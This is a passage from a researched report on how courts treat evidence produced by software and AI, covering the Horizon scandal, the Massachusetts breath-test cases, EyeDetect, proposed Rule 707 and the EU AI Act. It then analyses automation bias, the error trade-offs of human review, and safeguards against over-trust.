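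Courts then fell back on an older common-law rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary". A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute, once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side must prove that it was working.

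A sub-postmaster could see her own terminal and till, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. Without those records she had no evidence to rebut the presumption, and while the presumption stood, a court had little reason to suspect that the records existed.

The presumption only partly explains the Post Office convictions. English prosecutors must disclose material that undermines their case regardless of the presumption, and when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Keeping section 69 might not have helped much. In *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and held that such a witness need not be a computer expert. A Post Office manager could presumably have given the same assurance about Horizon.

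Reform has been slow. The ministry opened a call for evidence on 21 January 2025 and closed it that April. In September 2026 its page was still labelled "closed call for evidence", and the presumption apparently remains in force. The ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. That line may be hard to draw. Horizon both recorded each sale and generated the balance, so a bug in the recording would have made the balance wrong.

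PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that the presumption had stayed in place for many years and led to miscarriages of justice. It also warned that judges would need costly training and that reform would not work without funding.

### The Massachusetts breath tests

Massachusetts courts do test the reliability of machines. Kirk Camblin, a driver, challenged the Alcotest 7110 breath-testing device, and in 2015 the state's Supreme Judicial Court ruled that he was entitled to a hearing on its reliability before a jury could see his result, as Insurance Journal's *Mass. High Court Orders Hearing on Alcotest Breathalyzer’s Reliability* (2015) reported. After that hearing a judge found the device reliable, and the high court upheld the finding, according to Justia's *Commonwealth v. Camblin*.

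Drivers from across the state then challenged the newer Alcotest 9510, and the courts combined their cases as *Commonwealth v. Ananias*. In 2017 a judge accepted results from 14 September 2014 onwards. The problems with earlier results came mainly from the laboratory, the state police's Office of Alcohol Testing, which calibrated the devices but had no written procedures for doing so. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Decision casts doubt on ‘thousands’ of OUI cases* (2017) reported the ruling (OUI stands for operating under the influence).

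The judge had made that decision without all the evidence. It later emerged that the office had withheld hundreds of calibration records from the defence, including records of devices that had failed. The Massachusetts District Court's *Memorandum of Decision on Commonwealth's Motion to Admit Breath Tests Results* (2019) describes how the court approved a settlement in November 2018 that presumptively excluded results from the Alcotest 9510, then ruled on sanctions for the misconduct in January 2019, after a three-day hearing. The exclusion eventually covered tests from 1 June 2011 to 18 April 2019, including more than four years of results that the court had accepted as reliable.

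In 2013 Lindsay Hallinan learned that a breath test had put her blood alcohol at 0.23%, and she admitted to facts sufficient for a finding of guilt on a second drink-driving offence. In 2021 she asked to withdraw the admission. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, sent her case back to the lower court. It also ruled that courts must conclusively presume the government's misconduct was egregious when a defendant who took an Alcotest 9510 test during the eight-year period seeks to withdraw a plea because of that misconduct. Prosecutors also cannot use test results from that period in any pending case.

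Silvia (2023), in *Breath Test Litigation Update*, estimates that tens of thousands of convicted defendants could benefit. The addiction-treatment provider Bedrock Recovery Center puts the number at 27,000. Neither figure is a count of wrong readings, and probably nobody can find out how many there were, since the breath samples no longer exist.

Even with the presumption, a defendant must show a reasonable probability that she would not have pleaded guilty if she had known about the misconduct. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) refused to reverse one man's conviction, partly because he had driven into a house and admitted drinking. The same year, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *SJC* (2025), an appeals panel ruled that a judge should have held an evidentiary hearing before letting another driver withdraw his plea, even though the arresting trooper had been disciplined over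 fraudulent overtime claims.

### Why the operator could not see the fault

The officer who gives a breath test sees a number on a printout. The device produces it by measuring how strongly the breath sample affects a sensor and multiplying by a factor that technicians set during calibration, when they feed the device a vapour with a known amount of alcohol. In simplified form:

reading = calibration factor × sensor signal

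If the factor is 10% too high, a driver whose true level is 0.075% gets a reading of 0.0825%, which is over the legal limit of 0.08%. The error isn't apparent from the reading, and a second breath sample won't reveal it, because the device multiplies both samples by the same factor and the two readings agree. A badly calibrated eye tracker can likewise record gaze points that cluster tightly in the wrong place.

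A device can check itself against a gas of known concentration, which would catch many faults. But that check depends on the gas being labelled correctly, and one gas tests the device at only one concentration. The laboratory's calibration records contained the evidence of a deeper problem. An officer had no reason to ask for them, and when defence lawyers did ask, the laboratory withheld some.

A device would have to read nearly three times too high to turn a true level below 0.08% into Hallinan's 0.23%, far more than slight drift would cause. Her case depended on whether she would have made the same choice if she had known about the misconduct. A driver with a reading of 0.09% would have had more reason to doubt the number itself, but he couldn't have told from the printout whether his device was one of the bad ones.

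### EyeDetect in the courtroom

In 2018 a judge in Taos, New Mexico, allowed John Rael, who was on trial for the alleged rape of a 14-year-old girl, to present a passing EyeDetect score to the jury. Five of the 12 jurors voted to acquit, and the judge declared a mistrial. ABA Journal's *Law prof sees uphill climb for admission of EyeDetect lie-detecting technology* also reports that Jerrod Baum, accused of killing two young people in Utah, asked a judge to admit his EyeDetect and polygraph results.

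The score could have swayed someone, though the vote doesn't show whether it did. At the accuracy rates the test's developers report for new people, 84% of innocent people and 18% of guilty people pass, so an innocent person is about 4.7 times as likely to pass as a guilty one. A juror who accepted those laboratory figures and thought a defendant was 70% likely to be guilty would lower that estimate to 33% after hearing that he had passed.

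Defendants can also choose which results the jury hears about. If a guilty man takes the test privately and fails, his lawyer can say nothing about it and let him try again. If he has an 18% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, he has about a 45% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A judge who admits a pass should at least ask how many tests came before it.

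The law professor Laurie Levenson told the Washington Post that the technology faced "an uphill climb in almost any court", and the history of the polygraph supports her prediction. According to Leonetti, almost all American courts have for decades either banned polygraph results or allowed them only when both sides consent. New Mexico has been more permissive, so Rael's trial is a poor guide to what judges elsewhere will do. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts.

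Clark Freshman, another law professor, thinks EyeDetect results could be considered alongside other evidence. He argues that people can do worse than a coin flip at spotting lies, so it makes little sense to ignore a test that is right 70% or 80% of the time. His argument is serious, but it assumes that jurors would treat the score as one imperfect clue. The experiments on trust described earlier give some reason to doubt that, especially when the machine answers the question the jury has to decide.

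### The proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert to show that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule clearly covers a program when an expert uses it to reach an opinion. It is less clear what happens when nobody with expertise testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a face-recognition result after only pressing the button, without knowing how the system works.

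Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to the machine's output. The first version, published for comment in August 2025, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "basic scientific instruments" (draft text quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*). Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, was among them, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

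The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies. A note with the rule lists questions for judges, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and what records the system keeps or deletes. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

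None of these proposals is law. The committee decided to consult technical experts before going further and scheduled a symposium for October 2026, as Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule would not take effect for more than three years. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

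Commentators disagree about whether the rule is needed. A few told the committee that there was no problem yet to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation objected in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Parties could read a rule for machine output presented without an expert as permission to leave the expert out. The May redraft partly addresses this concern by normally requiring an expert.

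### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build certain AI systems and how police and others use them. Unlike a rule of evidence, it applies whether or not a case reaches court. Its strictest requirements, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must test them for accuracy, document them and build in automatic logs.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from this requirement where they consider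 it disproportionate, so the protection may be missing where a mistake would do the most harm.

The Act doesn't ban lie detectors, but it classes "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when they are used by or on behalf of the police, or in migration and border control. The provision on police polygraphs doesn't cover a private employer who tests staff after a theft, as in the office case, though the Act's separate rules on AI in employment might.

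The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing.

### What these rules would have required

Neither set of rules covered any of these cases. The table shows roughly what they would have required if they had been in force where and when each case arose.

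| Case | Rule 707, May 2026 draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Probably nothing, because it was ordinary accounting software | Probably nothing, for the same reason |
| Massachusetts breath tests | Probably nothing, unless a court counted the device as AI | Probably nothing |
| EyeDetect in the Rael trial | Notice and proof of reliability, normally through an expert | Nothing under the police provision if the defence arranged the test |
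| Face searches for Gatlin and Lipps | Nothing, because both cases ended before trial | Human oversight, and a two-person check unless the law waived it |

The new rules would probably not cover the two cases with the most convictions. Narrowing Rule 707 from machines to AI addressed the complaint that it was too broad. But the earlier version might have covered a system like Horizon, and an ordinary program can produce a false number as convincingly as a neural network can.

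Rules of evidence also have little effect on people who never go to trial. Hallinan gave up her trial after learning of the 0.23% reading, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. A judge who signs an arrest warrant does not apply the federal rules of evidence, so a rule about what a jury may hear would have come too late to prevent Gatlin's arrest.

The EU Act would have applied to the face searches earlier, but police could have met some of its demands without learning anything new. It forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded images. The St Louis detectives had a witness who had picked Gatlin's photograph after a hint, and the Fargo detective had made his own visual comparison, so both could have said they relied on more than the software. A second reviewer might have stopped them, but might also have agreed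 with them, as a second examiner and a unit chief did with the FBI's wrong match to Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

A different provision of the Act might have prevented the search that led to Lipps. It bans AI systems that build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview AI appears to do.

### Sound evidence that strict tests keep out

Every admission test also excludes some correct readings. Suppose the Massachusetts ruling covered 27,000 results and 2% of them were wrong by enough to matter. The court would have thrown out 26,460 sound readings to exclude 540 bad ones. Some of the people who benefited were surely over the limit, and drunk drivers kill people. The court excluded the results because nobody could reliably separate the good readings from the bad, and because the state had caused that problem by withholding the records.

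The British government worries that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working correctly, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. A fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents, and hardly anyone disputes that most of them are what they seem. Under section 69, the prosecution had to prove that the computer was working correctly even when the defence had no particular reason to doubt it.

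Strict tests can also hurt defendants. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI analysis of financial records to show that the government's theory doesn't fit the data. If the court insists on an expert to explain the program, a defendant who can't afford one may have to drop the evidence. The same could happen with simpler computer output, such as the bank records that cleared Lipps. If she had needed an expert to prove that the bank's computers were working before anyone would look at the records, she might have stayed in jail longer.

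A narrower rule would presume that routine records are accurate but require whoever relies on them to hand over error logs and records of failed calibrations and known bugs when the other side asks. A sub-postmaster could then have challenged Horizon without first proving that it was faulty, and Lipps's bank records would still have counted. The rule would depend on whoever holds this information disclosing it honestly, which the Massachusetts laboratory did not do.

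## Does technology remove human error or move it?

Courts ask for calibration records because a machine can be wrong in ways that its user cannot see. But people are often wrong too, so the fair comparison is between an investigation that uses the machine and the same investigation without it. Technology usually reduces the number of errors. The remaining errors tend to come from different people, and some are harder to find.

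### The case that machines remove error

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) cites research showing that people get worse at comparing faces when they hurry or work for a long time. A program gives the same two pictures the same score every time. The average person also gets 10% to 30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces wrong, depending on the test, while many of the best programs are more than 99.9% accurate on high-quality images.

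A program also applies one rule to everyone. Fingerprint examiners have changed their judgements after hearing that a suspect confessed, but if a program receives only the two prints, its result cannot be affected by a confession. That rule can still produce more errors for some groups than for others, as federal tests of face recognition found.

No person could do some of these searches by hand. In 2004, the FBI held roughly 470 million prints. An examiner who spent one minute on each would need almost 4,000 working years to finish a single search. Without the computer, police would never have found most of the people these searches correctly identify.

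Algorithms now match experts at some of these tasks. In 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported a test in which 184 people compared 20 extremely difficult pairs of faces. Trained face examiners did much better than students and fingerprint examiners, and the best algorithms did about as well as a highly trained professional. Combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings.

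This is probably because people and programs make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared forensic examiners, neural networks and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. All three groups reached similarly high accuracy in different ways. For instance, the super-recognisers decided quickly and favoured the answer "same person", while the examiners decided slowly and favoured neither answer.

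In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) examined when combining a person's judgment with a program's helps. They took 73 people's ratings of 84 pairs of faces and averaged each person's ratings with a program's. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair is rated more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.947 alone and 0.962 on average when combined with a person, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the program alone.

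Combining a person's judgments with the program's improved the result if the person was nearly as good as the program. Someone who scored 0.855 could help, but most people below that level made the result worse. When the researchers combined only the better people with the program and otherwise used the program alone, the average rose to 0.969. They chose the cut-off using the same data, so the gain may be smaller on other data. In the data from the 2018 test, combining everyone with the program lowered the average from 0.958 to 0.944.

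*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, which provides some of the best evidence from real work. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come from raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so AI support did not lead to more missed cancers. Police rarely have a comparable way to learn whom a search has missed.

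### How one mistake reaches every case

People still choose the questions, the training data, the decision threshold and the calibration, and a mistake in any of these can affect every later reading. In one eye-tracking test, about half of the innocent volunteers failed under one classifier but not under another. The faults in Horizon and the Massachusetts breath tests arose long before anyone read a result.

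If a program wrongly accepts a print, running it again on the same images will give the same wrong answer. A second examiner can catch the first one's mistake. If two examiners each wrongly accept 1% of non-matching prints, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly accept the same print in only 1 of every 10,000 non-matching comparisons.

A match threshold that is a sensible choice for one purpose can be a mistake for another. Barragan and colleagues note that evaluators often set commercial face recognition programs to wrongly match only one in a million pairs of different people. That setting would almost never cause a false match at a passport gate, which compares each traveller with one photograph. But a search of 250,000 mug shots would have about a 22% chance of producing at least one false match, and a search of a billion internet pictures would produce about 1,000. A stricter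 threshold would reduce these numbers but miss more true matches.

The person using a program may have no way to notice such a fault. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed that the program was little better than guessing, but an independent evaluation scored it at 0.63 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can spot an absurd warning, but cannot easily tell that the scores predict poorly across thousands of patients.

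### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Errors also move to the people who have to catch the machine's failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where computers controlled the process and human operators stood by. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to replace them, but the designers made errors too. They also left operators with the tasks they did not know how to automate, including taking over in an emergency.

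Bainbridge thought that automation made people worse at taking over from the computer. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer may be inexperienced when it fails. Emergencies also call for more skill than normal operation. She worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would never acquire.

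Watching the computer is hard too. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

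Bainbridge's most serious irony is that if a plant installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the operator cannot use that same judgement to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this an "impossible task". An officer deciding whether to accept a breath-test printout is in the same position.

A face or fingerprint examiner is better off than an operator taking over a reactor in an emergency, because the examiner still has both images and time to compare them. Much of what Bainbridge wrote about emergency takeovers therefore does not apply to examiners, but her advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" still does. A search program that returns 20 similar faces whether or not the culprit is in the database gives no obvious sign when it has failed.

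### Do people lose their skills?

Recent evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In the three months before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, when the date determined whether the system was on, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

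All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so this would be a remarkably fast loss of skill. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but something else may have caused it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

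With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before they had the AI. Trials usually find that AI increases detection, so the drop is a reason to suspect that the patients or the workload changed. But doctors could also have lost some skill, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

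A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
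|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement in the last phase, but three of them, who had found polyps less often than most of the others, did few colonoscopies in that phase. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, almost no difference from the first phase remained. They apparently learned little from the AI, although it helped them while it was on. A modest loss among the experienced doctors is still possible, because the estimate was imprecise and the study did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are probably the easiest to miss.

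The two studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern but do not establish that it happens. The risk for investigators probably depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. Fingerprint examiners who use AFIS still compare prints by eye every day, so they keep practicing that skill. Detectives who start every case with a face search get less practice at finding a suspect in other ways.

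### When does a human check help?

Even a skilled reviewer can make a good machine's results worse. Suppose a machine gives a yes-or-no answer and is wrong in a share m of cases. A reviewer catches a share c of its wrong answers but also wrongly overrides a share o of its right ones. The errors that remain are:

total error = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)o

Here, m(1 − c) is the rate of machine errors that the reviewer misses, and (1 − m)o is the rate of new errors that the reviewer adds. If the machine gives 1,000 answers and m is 5%, then 50 are wrong and 950 are right. If c is 50%, the reviewer corrects 25 of the 50 wrong answers. If o is 1%, the reviewer also spoils about 10 right answers, and the total error falls from 5% to 3.5%. If o is 5%, the reviewer spoils about 48, and the total error rises to 7.3%, which is worse than no review.

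Review reduces the number of errors only if the total is less than m:

m(1 − c) + (1 − m)o < m

Subtracting m from both sides and rearranging gives:

cm > (1 − m)o

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add. This gets harder as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly override. The table shows the largest share of right answers that a reviewer can override before review increases the total number of errors.

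| Machine's error rate (m) | Largest o if the reviewer catches 50% of errors | Largest o if the reviewer catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.53% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Automation bias lowers c. In the medical experiments described earlier, experts who had the right answer abandoned it about a third of the time when a machine contradicted them. If a reviewer working alone would be right in half of the cases the machine gets wrong, but abandons the right answer that often, the reviewer catches only a third of the machine's errors. Half may be too high for faces, because people and programs tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, as Mueller and colleagues note. If c falls to 10% while m stays at 5% and o at 1%, the total error is 5.5%, and the review adds more errors than it removes.

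But people who defer to a machine more often usually also reject fewer of its right answers, so o falls along with c. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 94 people face pairs with answers from a program that was right about 93% of the time. They told participants its accuracy was 95% for one set of pairs and 70% for another. When told 95%, participants did better when the program was right, but its wrong answers reduced their accuracy more.

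Automation bias can reduce the total number of errors while letting more of the machine's errors through. If a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches half of them but overrides 5% of the machine's right answers leaves about 73 errors, 25 of them the machine's. A more deferential reviewer who catches 10% and overrides 0.5% leaves about 50 errors, 45 of them the machine's. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would prefer the second reviewer, even if the reviewer's job was to catch the machine's errors.

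The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in a criminal investigation. Suppose that every answer is a proposed match, and that accepting a false match is ten times as bad as rejecting a true one. Review is then worthwhile if 10cm > (1 − m)o. With an m of 5% and a c of 50%, the reviewer could reject up to 26% of the true matches and do more good than harm. Human review of a face search that could put someone in jail may therefore be worthwhile even if it makes the results less accurate overall.

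### Testing the model against experiments

Carragher and colleagues tested a program with a 5% error rate. They asked 160 people to judge 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with the program's answers, and told them it was right 95% of the time. Participants got 82.2% right alone and 91.3% with the program's help, but they would have done better by always agreeing with it.

Participants' total error was 8.7%. Under the model, this means they overrode 3.9% of the program's right answers if they caught none of its errors, and 9.2% if they caught all of them. When the program's error rate is 5%, even a reviewer who catches every error makes total error worse by overriding more than 5.3% of the right answers. Participants who said beforehand that they trusted the program improved more than those who did not. Excessive trust was evidently not the main problem in this experiment, but each participant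 saw only two wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well people catch errors.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

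People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in the model.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, so m was 27%.

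| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they introduced none of their own. On the hotel review task, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The model takes c and o as given, so it does not predict this, but it is consistent with the result.

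The pattern has persisted since the arrival of generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the data may be wrong.

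Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This was only an association, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that some of the loss comes from asking a person to repeat a judgement that the machine makes better.

The way human and machine judgements were combined probably explains why these results seem to conflict with NIST's finding that an examiner and an algorithm do best together. In the NIST work, the examiners never saw the algorithm's score, and the researchers combined the ratings afterwards. In the experiments by Carragher and others, people saw the program's answer and could overrule it. Kokje and colleagues reviewed earlier face-matching studies of this second type and found none in which people with AI, on average, beat the AI alone. Police examiners, too, usually see the program's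 candidates before making a judgement.

### Which errors fall, and which become harder to find?

Technology is most likely to reduce errors that come from fatigue, inconsistency and the limits of human search. The gain is greatest when the machine is much better than the person and somebody can check its results, as in the breast-screening trial. An agency that now relies on untrained staff to compare faces would probably make fewer mistakes with a good program, even if the staff sometimes overruled it wrongly.

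Errors of judgement about how to use the machine replace some of these errors. One reason to keep people involved, according to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, is that they can decide when automated matching is inappropriate. The detective in Christopher Gatlin's case made that decision badly when he searched with a picture of a half-hidden face. Without face recognition, he might have failed to identify anyone. Instead, he identified the wrong man, and for the person accused that is a worse error than a missed suspect.

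The machine's rare, convincing errors are the hardest to detect. Barragan and colleagues point out that when a good program wrongly matches two people, they probably look alike to a human reviewer as well. A missed match can be easier to explain, because the reviewer may see that a mask or an injury caused it. A reviewer may therefore catch many of the program's missed matches but few of its false matches, and a single figure for c would not show this difference.

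False matches are even harder to catch when they are rare. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that Mueller and colleagues describe, people missed about 25% of the mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. The participants had no program to help them, so automation bias cannot explain the change. If reviewers respond in the same way to a program's false matches, halving the number of false matches will not halve the number that reviewers miss. For example, if reviewers caught 75% of the program's errors when it erred in 2% of cases, but only 50% when it erred in 1%, errors would get through in 0.5% of cases both times.

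## Which safeguards reduce over-trust?

If reviewers miss a larger share of a program's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer, asking them to pay attention will not be enough. Most safeguards change what reviewers see, when they see it, or what they must find before acting. A good safeguard raises the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch (c in the last section's formula) without too large an increase in the share of its right answers that they override (o). Researchers have tested some safeguards in experiments, while others rest on argument or a few known cases.

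| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | Experiments, mixed results | Time and irritation |
| Explaining the machine's answer | Experiments, mixed results | Can make wrong answers more convincing |
| Withholding irrelevant facts | Experiments, favourable | Someone has to filter the file |
| Revealing irrelevant facts late | Experiments, no protection found | Someone has to filter the file |
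| Hiding scores and shuffling lists | Mostly a proposal | Slower searches |
| Blind verification | Experiments show that knowing the first result biases the second | A second examiner's time |
| Adding known-innocent candidates | Experiments, mixed results | More missed matches |
| Planting known errors in casework | Mostly a proposal | Many extra comparisons |
| Requiring independent corroboration | Police rules and known cases | Some correct leads go nowhere |

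### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty decision. An investigator could apply it by writing down a judgement before looking at the machine's result.

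In the main experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under cognitive forcing, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the same material.

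| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. It barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without it. This means c rose from 8% to 27%, but o also rose, from about 28% to 33%. Forcing could still be worthwhile in a criminal investigation if accepting a false match does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

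People who decide first can still over-trust a machine. The physicians who used CORA recorded their own answers before seeing its choice, but they still gave up about a third of their right answers when its choice differed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

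Investigators can also start defending their first judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendation more and accepted it more often when it agreed with their own judgement. A detective who writes down "probably her" before opening a report may check the result less carefully if she failed the test than if she passed.

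People also tend to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. If use is voluntary, an agency's staff will probably skip the first step on busy days. Software could withhold the result until the examiner enters a judgement, but the examiner could still enter "inconclusive" every time. Jovchevski and colleagues propose other tools to slow people down before they accept a recommendation, but these are untested design ideas.

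When examiners record their conclusions before seeing a program's result, a supervisor can see what the result changed, even if the record doesn't affect the final decision. Without that record, the supervisor can't tell whether an examiner reached the same conclusion independently or deferred to the program.

### When explanations help

Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining a program's answers is often not enough to reduce automation bias. An explanation may help people spot a bad reason for an answer, but *AI Watchdog* notes that it can also make them more willing to accept wrong advice.

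The meal experiment suggests one reason. The explanations gave each substitute's estimated reduction in carbohydrate and similarity in flavour, but the AI's mistake came earlier, when it failed to recognise an ingredient. Someone could study the reasons for replacing the carrots and never notice that the AI had missed the rice. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful person could have found the error by comparing the list with the picture. Every participant who received a suggestion could also see an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have relied on the AI less without one.

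In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. If a fingerprint program marks the points it matched on both prints, an examiner can look at each pair. But an investigator can't check a statement that pupil size contributed 60% of an employee's deception score, because the investigator can't see what her pupils would have done if she had told the truth.

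Giving people part of an explanation, so that they work out the rest, has not proved better than giving them all of it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the idea that ease of checking matters, since people can easily check a spelling correction once they see it. The result may not apply to a match between two blurred faces, which is harder to check.

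### Controlling the order of information

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. A fingerprint examiner first studies only the print from the crime scene, records its features and states how confident they are. The examiner then sees a suspect's print, and the procedure limits how far they may revise the first analysis.

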